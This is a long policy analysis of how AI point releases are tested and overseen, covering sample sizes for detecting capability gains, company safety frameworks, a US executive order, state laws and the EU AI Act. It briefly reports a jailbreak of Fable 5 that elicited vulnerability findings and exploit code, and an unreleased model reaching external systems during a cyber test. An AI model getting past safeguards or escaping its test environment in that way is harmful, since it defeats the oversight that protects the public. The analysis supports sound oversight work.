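Suppose a model can solve 40% of some large population of tasks, and an update raises this to 50%. A tester tries each version on a random sample. The tester wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise, which statisticians call 80% power, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. With separate samples, the approximate number of tasks needed for each version is:

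n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, and 7.85 comes from the chosen power and false-alarm rate. Detecting a rise from 40% to 50% takes 7.85 × 0.49 ÷ 0.01, or about 385 tasks. A rise from 40% to 43% takes about 4,200. The formula divides by the square of the gap, so narrowing the gap from ten points to three multiplies the number of tasks by about eleven. The 40 Cybench challenges in the 2024 Sonnet test were enough to detect a rise of about thirty points, if each model tried each challenge once.

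The tasks must also be independent. Ten variants of one puzzle provide less information than ten different puzzles. If tasks come in families of ten, and results within a family have a correlation of 0.2, the number of tasks needed rises from 385 to nearly 1,100.

Running both versions on the same tasks brings the number down. Part of the noise in a comparison comes from one version getting harder tasks than the other, and shared tasks remove it. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) sets out this paired approach for language models. The usual test for pass-or-fail results, McNemar's test, uses only the tasks on which the models disagree, and *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) shows that power rises as the two models agree more often. Neighbouring versions of one model should agree often. If d is the share of tasks on which their results differ, the number of shared tasks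 is roughly:

n = 7.85 × [d − (p₂ − p₁)²] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The last column of this table assumes that 5% of all the tasks are ones that the old version solved and the new version fails.

| True change | Separate tasks, per version | Shared tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 40% to 43% | 4,231 | 1,126 |
| 40% to 50% | 385 | 150 |
| 40% to 52% | 267 | 113 |
| 40% to 70% | 40 | 28 |

Running both versions on the same tasks helps a lot, but detecting a three-point change still takes more than a thousand tasks. The tester also needs working access to the old version, ideally without safeguards, and has to run it with the same tools and settings as the new one.

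When a comparison finds no significant difference between two models, the sample may have been too small to detect one. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that such a result, on a benchmark too small to detect a given gap, does not show that the models are equal.

### Small changes that add up

Suppose ten updates in a row each raise a model's success rate by three points, from 40% to 70% in all. A tester compares each version with the one just before it, using a separate sample of 100 tasks per version. Each comparison has about a 7% chance of showing a significant difference. That chance would be 5% if nothing had changed, so the tester can hardly tell a real change from a false alarm. The tester could accurately report "no significant change" ten times while the model gained thirty points.

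The gap between the tenth update and the original is thirty points, which a test using the same 100 tasks per version would detect more than 99% of the time. Testers should therefore compare each update with the last fully tested version as well as with its immediate predecessor. The comparison with the predecessor can show which update introduced a sudden change.

Making two comparisons instead of one raises the chance of a false alarm. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) recommends correcting for this when several models are compared on the same test. A simple correction is to halve the accepted false-alarm rate for each comparison. In the example, this raises the number of tasks from 385 to about 466, a modest increase that is worth accepting to catch slow drift.

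Real updates can keep increasing a model's capabilities, though by unequal amounts. Mythos 5 was modestly better than Mythos Preview at developing exploits, 5.1 equalled or beat 5 across Anthropic's cyber tests, and 5.2 improved again at finding flaws. Mowshowitz makes the same point about biology, writing that "The frog continues to boil". He thinks it unlikely that the small gain in 5.2 crossed a dangerous line, but doubts that the current method would catch the model that does cross it before release.

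### When a full retest wastes testers' time

The best objection to testing every point release is that there are too few testers. UK AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years, while the leading companies now issue updates every few weeks. When biologists grade another set of nearly identical plans, or red teamers repeat last month's attacks, they have less time to test the next model that is substantially more capable.

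The strength of this objection depends on the kind of test. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that experts spent five months building Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. Once a test runs automatically, repeating it on a new version takes little expert time, apart from checking that the set-up works. The objection is much stronger against repeating expert interviews, manual red teaming or biology exercises for every update.

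Testers can also run a lighter check instead of a full retest. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on 212 benchmark scores from Anthropic, a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member, and added a few of its own tasks. This saves a lot of work, but most of the evidence comes from the company being examined. A lighter check is more convincing when the tester chooses the tasks and runs both the old and new versions.

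A large enough check of this kind can provide evidence for the carry-over argument. If the two versions are equally good overall but their results differ on 10% of tasks, running both on about 250 tasks would give a tester an 80% chance of ruling out a rise of five points or more. The risk of wrongly ruling out such a rise would be 5%. If the last fully tested version was well over five points below the level of concern, a full retest of that ability would then add little, and the scarce-testers reply holds. It also holds when only the price or speed has changed, or when a new filter doesn't change the weights and testers need to examine only the filter.

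The reply fails when the last full test gave a borderline result, when small updates have accumulated since then, or when the update adds tools that the old test never covered. A cheap rerun also doesn't help once a model has reached the top of the scale. UK AISI could run GPT-6.2 Astra's successor on Zero Energy for very little money, but the success rate could only stay the same or fall. Measuring any further gain would require a harder network, which means more months of expert work.

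## How companies and testers agree which updates are shared

An outside tester can choose between a full retest and a lighter check only if the developer hands over the update. Two decisions matter here, and on the published terms the developer makes both. Under its own safety framework, it decides whether the update needs a new internal assessment. Under a voluntary agreement, it decides whether to give a government institute or another tester access before release. The answers can differ. In October 2024 the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not meet Anthropic's trigger for a full evaluation, yet Anthropic shared it with both governments. (Executive Order 14409 and several statutes add duties of their own, separate from this voluntary route.)

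### What the agreements with governments cover

In August 2024, NIST announced the first US agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, and said its institute would get access to "major new models" before and after public release. The updated agreements, which Axios describes as memoranda of understanding, reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

NIST described the May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in broader terms. They allow the government to evaluate AI models before and after their public release and to do other research. The announcement names no models, does not limit access to major ones, and does not mention point releases. The omission of the word "major" could mean that the new agreements cover smaller updates, but this is weak evidence because the press release only summarises the terms. NIST adds that the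 agreements were drafted to allow quick responses as AI advances.

The right to test after release matters most for point releases. If a company releases an update before CAISI has seen it, CAISI can still test it under the agreement, but customers will already have access to it.

The announcement also doesn't say how much notice a developer must give, how long access lasts, or whether CAISI can ask for an update that nobody offered. Evaluators give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from across the government. NIST gives the number of CAISI's evaluations but doesn't list them, so outsiders cannot tell whether a particular point release was tested unless CAISI or the developer publishes that information.

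The British government signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025. The memoranda are voluntary and broad. They also cover topics such as public services, and they have not guaranteed UK AISI access to every update. Anthropic reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute in September 2026, more than a year after signing.

Private testers depend even more on the developer's choice. Before the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI promised tests by government agencies and "select AI safety organizations", which OpenAI chose. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot, announced in November 2026, that brings METR, Apollo Research and two other groups on site for work that goes beyond single releases.

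### Anthropic's trigger

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in its current version, 3.4, on July 8. Every three to six months the company must publish a Risk Report, which covers the dangers of all its public models and some internal ones. It does not have to publish one with each release. Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis of a single model in either of these cases:

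- It releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public.
- It determines that a model in use inside the company could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of every model already analysed. It then has 30 days to publish.

The policy puts no number on "significantly". The October 2024 version called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure of training that counts better methods as well as more computing power) or after six months of accumulated improvements from post-training (further training after a model's main training run). That interval had previously been three months. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, and the current version relies instead on the company's judgement and the regular Risk Reports.

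The trigger compares a new model with every model Anthropic has analysed, not just its predecessor, so a cheaper model can improve a great deal without setting it off. For example, much of the jump in hacking ability from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 would not count, because Mythos 5.1 had reached the same level of ability three weeks earlier. This approach makes sense if the worry is about what the public can newly do, but less so if the stronger model went only to trusted partners and the cheaper one goes to everybody.

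The rule also handles gradual gains poorly. A system card can count as a public analysis. If every point release comes with a card that analyses its risks, the threshold rises with each update, and small gains might never require a separate analysis. The Risk Report is the backstop because it must cover every public model, whether or not anyone noticed a jump.

The policy's four thresholds concern known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Anthropic also tests hacking ability, but the policy doesn't set a level at which it would call for stronger protections.

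None of this guarantees an outside test. The policy requires outside review of a Risk Report only when the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important. To count as highly capable, a model must be able to replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or the pace of AI progress must have doubled for reasons that plausibly include automated research. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also ask for a review. The reviewers get an almost complete copy of the report, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They judge the company's reasoning. The policy does not require Anthropic to give them the model to test or to delay a release until they comment.

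### OpenAI's trigger

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High for models that significantly increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes and Critical for models that open up new routes. The framework applies to any new or updated deployment that has "a plausible chance of ..." and poses risks that no existing Safeguards Report addresses. A Safeguards Report describes the protections against a given danger and how well they work.

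OpenAI's examples of what the rule covers include every frontier model it plans to release, significant changes to how it offers an existing model (such as letting customers fine-tune it), and incremental updates with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". A footnote says that a model fine-tuned from one below High will ordinarily need no extra safety measures unless there is reason to believe its capabilities have risen significantly.

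"Unexpectedly" is an odd word here, because an expected gain can be just as dangerous as a surprise. A company that trains a model for months to make it better at coding expects it to improve. The general rule about a plausible chance should also cover expected gains, so the wording may not matter much in practice. But it leaves room for argument about the kind of update that developers release most often.

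The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, settles doubtful cases. If the framework applies, OpenAI must run automated evaluations before deployment and give the group the results. The group can accept them or recommend a "deep dive", which may involve expert red teamers or outside evaluators. OpenAI commits to independent capability testing only if it decides that a deployment warrants deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible". Company leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendations on safeguards.

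A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, sets out how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. For models subject to the EU's AI Act, it requires a new risk assessment and an updated report when OpenAI has reasonable grounds to believe something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risk. One example it gives is further post-training that materially changes what a model can do. OpenAI also says it may run "lighter-touch" evaluations when it releases an updated model.

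Every six months OpenAI must decide whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It can skip the update if a model's capabilities have not materially changed, if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's code of practice, or if a more capable model is due in less than a month. A company that releases models every few weeks could qualify for the last exemption at almost any of these checks.

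These rules may soon change. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI was still applying the existing thresholds on September 1, when it placed GPT-6 Astra at Critical for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes an added internal review, held before a model moves from research to use by staff and again before release.

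### Google's trigger

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, contains the clearest definition of an update. Google treats two versions as the same model if their base capabilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. Before the first external release of a new frontier model, it carries out a critical capability assessment, which measures how close the model is to Google's danger thresholds. A later version of the same model gets another one only if it meets both of these conditions:

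- The version has meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance.
- Google believes that the increase could materially undermine its justification for treating the model's risks as acceptable.

When a post-training run ends, Google examines various checkpoints to see whether capabilities have risen. It looks at each checkpoint's origin, size, types of input and output, and scores on general benchmarks. It may also run lighter versions of its danger tests.

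Google compares an update with the last checkpoint that had a critical capability assessment, rather than simply with the previous release. This helps prevent small changes from adding up unnoticed over several releases. The weakness is that the comparison relies on general benchmarks. A model could become much better at one dangerous task while its general scores barely change, and Google does not commit to running the tests for dangerous capabilities in that case.

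The framework gives little detail about who makes the judgement. It refers to "the appropriate governance function" for approving a release, but names no committee or post. Google writes that it may engage external parties, including governments, in testing "where appropriate". If a model reached a critical level and posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, Google would aim to share relevant information with government authorities. That information may include test results and plans for reducing the risk, but the framework does not commit Google to giving access to the model.

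In practice, Google goes further than this for big releases. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on independent external testing for weapons, cybersecurity and manipulation. But Gemini 4 is a full version change, so the report doesn't show how Google would treat a smaller update such as 4.1.

### One invented update under all three frameworks

Suppose a developer sells a model called version 4, which it fully assessed before release. It trains the same base model for three more months and produces version 4.1. The new version fixes 70% of the bugs in a coding benchmark, up from 55%, and its scores on biology questions hardly change.

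Google would count 4.1 as the same model, so a new critical capability assessment would not be automatic. But the end of a post-training run normally prompts a check, and a fifteen-point gain would be hard to dismiss as immaterial. The outcome would then depend on how far version 4 was below the threshold for cyberattacks. If it was far below, Google could reasonably decide that better coding does not undermine the earlier conclusion. If it was close, Google should assess 4.1 in full.

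At OpenAI, the testing required for 4.1 depends heavily on how the company classifies it. If 4.1 is a new frontier model, OpenAI must run the automated evaluations. If it is an incremental update, the Safety Advisory Group may have to decide whether the coding gain creates a plausible chance of crossing a threshold that existing safeguards do not address. If version 4 was just below High for cybersecurity, the framework clearly applies to 4.1. If version 4 had already reached High, OpenAI has a Safeguards Report for that level, and 4.1 needs a new assessment only if it might reach Critical. A more dangerous starting model can therefore lead to less new assessment. OpenAI could argue that the stronger protections are already in place, but that assumes they still work on a more capable model.

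Under Anthropic's original policy, three months of post-training would have been enough to require a comprehensive assessment. Under the October 2024 version, it would not have been enough unless effective compute had also risen fourfold. The length of training no longer matters. Anthropic would now ask whether 4.1 is significantly more capable than every model it has already analysed in public. If the company had a stronger model with a published analysis, 4.1 probably wouldn't be, and its analysis would wait until the next Risk Report.

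| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine step for 4.1 | Covers it in the next Risk Report | May run lighter-touch evaluations | Checks for capability gains after post-training |
| Condition for a further assessment | Significantly more capable than every model already analysed | Plausible chance of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards don't address | Material gain that could undermine the case for accepting the risk |
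| Who decides | The company; its Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy | Safety Advisory Group, in doubtful cases | The company; the framework names no post or committee |
| Outside test before release | No requirement | If OpenAI deems it warranted and feasible | If Google considers it appropriate |

All three companies would probably look at 4.1 in some way before selling it, but they could fully follow their frameworks without sending it to CAISI, UK AISI or METR.

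### Why developers keep the choice, and what critics reply

The best-documented reason is time. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) reports that a 2024 round of evaluations finished three days after its three-month deadline. The company thought the extra days had helped its staff draw out more of the model's ability, and it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation". Some evaluations from that period had lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step. OpenAI has a related worry, noting in its framework that it releases better models more often than before. It responds with automated tests for each covered release and deeper studies from time to time.

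This is a good reason to run fewer deep tests, but not a reason for the developer to choose which updates get one. A tester could also make that choice, especially if it had the automated test results for every update.

Security has become a more serious concern in 2026. OpenAI tightened its sandboxes and network access after an unreleased model reached external systems during an internal cyber test, eWeek reported. Its new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). A small outside organisation might struggle to match that monitoring, and every extra tester with access to a model without safeguards adds another place where something can go wrong. OpenAI responded by recommending security controls to its testing partners, which suggests that it considers the problem manageable. The incident also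 happened during OpenAI's own testing, so keeping a model in-house does not make the tests safe. The concern applies less to CAISI, whose agreements allow testing in classified environments.

Developers also argue that fixed triggers can backfire. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, gives one justification for rewriting the policy. Under the old version, crossing a capability threshold could force Anthropic to adopt very costly protections or even pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed it. The current trigger for a separate analysis requires only some work and brings some publicity, so the temptation to avoid it should be weaker, though some remains because the company still judges its own model shortly before it wants to sell it.

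Competition is another reason. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This explains why a company would not unilaterally promise to delay a release. It is a much weaker reason not to share an update with testers, who can work on a model without delaying its release.

Critics mainly object that so much discretion leaves little to hold a company to. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that the policy's "fundamental design principle is flexibility", and that the rewrite broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. He still expects the policy to have some influence on what Anthropic does. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* similarly concludes that OpenAI's framework "isn't much of a commitment" and notes that it contains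 little about the evaluations themselves. The wording on outside tests supports both critics, because a company that never found a test "warranted", "feasible" or "appropriate" would not have broken any rule.

Anthropic partly agrees. Its policy recommends that third parties eventually decide which developers must provide risk analyses and whether their arguments are good enough. Even then, it would let one analysis cover a broad category of models, so that not every release needs a new one. For now, the policy provides for an outside review about once a year of whether the company has followed its main procedures, but not of whether its judgements were correct. If Anthropic wrongly decided that version 4.1 was not significantly more capable, the reviewer could still find that it had complied.

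## What orders and laws require when a model is updated

A company can wrongly decide that an update is too small to assess and still comply fully with its own policy. Laws and government orders are harder for a company to change, and several now cover frontier models: a US federal executive order of June 2026, state laws in California, New York and Illinois, and the EU's AI Act. None of their published rules requires a developer to give every update to a government tester before release, and most let the developer judge whether an update is large enough to be covered.

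### The steps in Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the executive order on June 2, 2026, and the Federal Register published it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs federal agencies and places no duty on AI companies. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days, until August 1, to set up the following process.

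1. Benchmark: the agencies develop classified tests of advanced cyber capabilities and set a threshold. They share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

2. Designation: the director of the NSA determines whether a model is a covered frontier model, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and others. A developer can ask about a model that is still under development.

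3. Government access: the developer can give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".

4. Trusted partners: the developer and the government together select organisations that will get early access, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences.

The 30-day period in the third step ends when the model is released to trusted partners, who get it before the public, so a public launch could come well over 30 days after the government first sees the model. People often describe the period as ending at public release, as the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #75* does. The 30 days are also a maximum, and the order sets no minimum, so a developer that handed over a model for two days would comply. According to the legal news site Mondaq, officials had earlier considered a 90-day review.

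Under its final clause, nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. This is narrower than a promise that the government will not block a release, because it limits only what that section authorises. Another part of the order preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. The order also gives companies no rights they could enforce in court.

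CAISI, which holds the testing agreements with developers, has no leading role. The order only requires the agencies to consult the commerce secretary, through the director of NIST, CAISI's parent body. The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model would not meet the threshold just by becoming much more useful for making biological weapons.

### How the order would treat a point release

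The order does not mention updates or new versions. Because designation depends on what a model can do, the version number and the amount of new training should not matter. If version 4 is just below the threshold and 4.1 is just above it, 4.1 qualifies as a covered frontier model even though the change was small. This is sensible, since a small update can turn an attack that usually fails into one that usually works.

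The order is less clear about updates to a model that is already covered. A successor with better hacking skills would presumably also exceed the threshold, but the order does not settle whether the designation passes to it automatically or whether the government can ask for another 30 days. If each update started a new 30-day period, a company that released one every month would have a model under government review almost all the time.

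A change to a model's safeguards could move it across the threshold, depending on how the NSA tests it. Fable 5, which is Mythos 5 with filters added, might be over the threshold if the NSA tests it without the filters and under it if the NSA tests the product that customers use. The benchmark is classified, so outsiders cannot tell which version the agency tests.

The process also depends on the developer voluntarily telling the government about an unreleased update. The government cannot designate an update it does not know about, and the order does not require anyone to report one.

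### The unpublished August framework

The agencies had to turn the last three steps into a voluntary framework. On August 3 the White House announced that it had met the deadline but would not publish the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. An official told Axios that the administration did not intend to broadcast a document just because it was unclassified.

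White House staff went through the framework with companies the next day. According to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026), the staff did not let anyone scan or photograph it, so even the companies have had to rely largely on memory. The public knows the contents only through anonymous accounts of these discussions. Several news outlets agree on the main points, but nobody outside can check the exact wording.

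Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) gives the fullest account. A covered frontier model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks, but the framework does not clearly define the last two conditions. Officials from various parts of the government review the model, keeping it in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. During the review, "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes this to mean that a company's own staff might have to restrict their use of the model. That would hinder developers that use unreleased models to write code and give them a reason not to submit every small update.

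The "state-of-the-art" condition matters for point releases because it compares a model with its rivals. Claude Opus 5.5 roughly matched Mythos 5.1 in hacking ability, so it could count as state of the art because it was level with the leader, or not count because it added nothing new. One of Axios's sources said the definition amounts to the government telling companies "you know what I mean". The definition is so loose that the developer again has to judge which updates count.

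Officials also encouraged companies to submit versions as close to public release as possible, rather than early checkpoints. This makes the government more likely to test what customers will get, but leaves less time to fix a problem by retraining.

Three people familiar with the policy said that the framework exempts open-weight models, whose weights the developer publishes for anyone to download and alter (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). The text also expressly disclaims any restriction on open models after their release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The exemption may not last, because officials told companies that they were considering extending the framework to open models (Mitchell, 2026, *SCOOP: Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*).

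Open-weight models are the hardest to track through later updates, since anyone with enough computing power can retrain a copy and nobody can recall the original. Some of the strongest come from Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Moonshot AI. Joseph Hoefer of the consultancy Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for the Chinese models. A voluntary scheme does give Chinese developers little reason to take part, but that does not explain why the framework should leave out American open-weight models too.

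### Disclosures about the framework since August

The administration's defenders say the document should stay private for national security reasons and because it is changing. One critic, Neil Chilson of the technology policy group the Abundance Institute, told Mitchell that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works. More than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*).

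Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against the abuse of executive power, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued on September 1. In its first response, the government released 132 pages but blacked out almost everything, as screenshots in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) show. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to a few categories of documents, including the framework and the list of trusted partners.

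On October 30 the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the index that came with the refusal lists a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31. Another 28 records, dated June 25 to September 17, are messages to AI companies about which trusted partners the government had cleared for early access to a covered model. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reported the refusal, and that the two sides had reached an agreement in September.

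The messages suggest that officials were approving partners more than a month before the framework was finished and were still doing so in mid-September. The index does not name the models, so it is unclear from the index whether any were point releases.

The government is withholding the framework partly under an exemption for classified national security information, but in August an official implied that the framework was unclassified. The government may have classified it later, or the official may have been imprecise. As of November 6, the government had not published the text, and Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal.

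### The June export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The government first intervened in a release seven weeks before the framework was ready. On June 12 at 5:21 pm, three days after launching Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive to cut off foreign nationals' access. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic said the directive gave no specific details of the security concern.

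The concern seems to have come from a report by Amazon researchers. They had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that led it to identify several software vulnerabilities, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic described the method as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix any problems.

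Another reason may have been that the government was worried about what the underlying model could do if anyone got past the filters. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an official who told Axios that the administration had already tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. The official wanted the model locked down until the government's own security systems were better protected.

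The Commerce Department did not publish the directive or its legal basis. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the most likely basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department privately inform a company by letter that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department has often used these letters to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. They usually concern particular customers, whereas this directive covered every foreign national, including those in the United States.

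The government restored access in stages, first allowing a limited set of trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* reports that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. The new classifier blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. On June 30 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

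Fable 5 therefore returned with a safeguard update that a government institute had examined. A company could normally make this kind of change overnight without telling anyone. The executive order did not require Anthropic to have the update tested, but the government's export-control powers gave the company a strong reason to do so.

### GPT-5.6's limited preview and clearance

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6, numbered as a point release after GPT-5.5, to everyone in late June. On June 26 it instead gave the model to a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes the company as saying it did this at the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news" and said the company was working with the government to make the model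 available to everyone as fast as it could.

On July 8, twelve days later, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch by OpenAI. No public record shows that the NSA had designated GPT-5.6 as a covered frontier model, and the agencies had until August 1 to finish the benchmark. Still, the case shows that the government paid attention to an update despite its modest version number, and that it could delay a public launch without issuing a formal directive.

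### Whether this amounts to licensing

A licensing system normally requires a company to get permission before it sells a product. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration has created one in practice. It accepts that no single step amounts to licensing, but says the export controls on Anthropic acted as an implicit threat to every other developer. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, concludes from GPT-5.6 that the government had adopted a policy for the whole industry rather than singling out Anthropic.

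Some critics on the right agree. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" in private. Lutnick's own wording supports their case, since he wrote when the controls ended that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

The opposing argument starts from the order's text. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, describes the order as expanding voluntary oversight while "stopping short of formal licensing". It warns that some models could escape review if major developers declined to take part or if the government defined covered models too narrowly. Anthropic launched Fable 5 without permission, apparently against the administration's wishes, and broke no law by doing so. OpenAI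 could legally have refused the request it received.

Others think the government had good reason to act, whatever its actions should be called. The Center for AI Safety argued that if people could easily bypass Fable's safeguards, the model could pose risks that would prompt intervention in any other technology. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Anthropic supports a power to block unsafe releases, but wants Congress to legislate it, with a transparent process based on technical facts.

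The Congressional Research Service is right about the order's legal effect, since a developer that ignores the framework breaks no rule in it. The critics are more persuasive about what happened in June and July. Within four weeks, the government shut down two models and delayed a third, and after that no company could safely assume that the next request was optional. But two interventions, both made before the framework was complete, are weak evidence of a permanent system. The messages about trusted partners show that some vetting continued until at least mid-September, but they don't show whether a company could have launched without it.

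For updates, the present arrangement has a disadvantage that an ordinary licensing law would probably avoid. Such a law would normally specify which changes to an approved product need new approval. Here the government has published no such rule, so a cautious developer has to ask about any update that might alarm an official, while a bolder one can decide that its update is too minor to mention. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, lists which models the framework covers among the points that were still unclear in October, along with whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. (Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article.)

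### California, New York and Illinois

Mintz's *AI Washington Report July 2026 Edition* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, contrasts the federal benchmark with the main state laws, which identify frontier models by the computing power used in training. A computing threshold makes it much easier to tell whether an updated model is covered. California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. A point release built on a frontier model is therefore also a frontier model, even if the developer changed very little.

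The developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments in the report and explain how much outside evaluators were involved. The law does not require outside evaluators, so a company could lawfully report that it used none.

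SB 53 does not define "substantially modified". Each large developer must instead publish a framework that explains, among other things, how it decides when a modification is substantial enough to need a report. The company therefore sets its own threshold, much as it does under a voluntary policy, but the law requires it to follow what it wrote. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. This gives companies a reason to keep their definitions vague, because a precise definition carries a greater risk of penalties.

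New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and amendments in 2026 brought it close to California's law. Both laws use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and require disclosure for new and substantially modified models, but neither requires an outside test before release. New York's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will help oversee the law.

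Illinois's AI Safety Measures Act is the first state law to mandate independent safety audits of frontier models, according to Mintz's *AI Washington Report August 2026 Edition* (2026), which calls the other two regimes "disclosure-only". An outside auditor could challenge a developer that had misjudged an update. But an audit differs from a pre-deployment test, and audits at fixed intervals could miss several point releases in between.

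The invented version 4.1 gained fifteen points in coding and almost nothing in biology. If version 4 was over the computing threshold, 4.1 is too. In California, the developer would decide whether the coding gain met its own definition of a substantial modification. If so, it would have to publish a report, but would not have to show 4.1 to anyone outside the company first.

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

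The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, one-tenth of the American states' threshold. The company behind such a model must evaluate it, including through adversarial testing, and must assess and reduce its risks. The Act itself does not require outsiders to do the testing.

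Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, a model's lifecycle begins with its main pre-training run and includes any further development by the same company. An update made by post-training is therefore still the same model, even if the company gives it a new name. Whether Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 count as new under the guidelines depends on whether there was a new pre-training run, not on Anthropic's description of them as "a new large language model."

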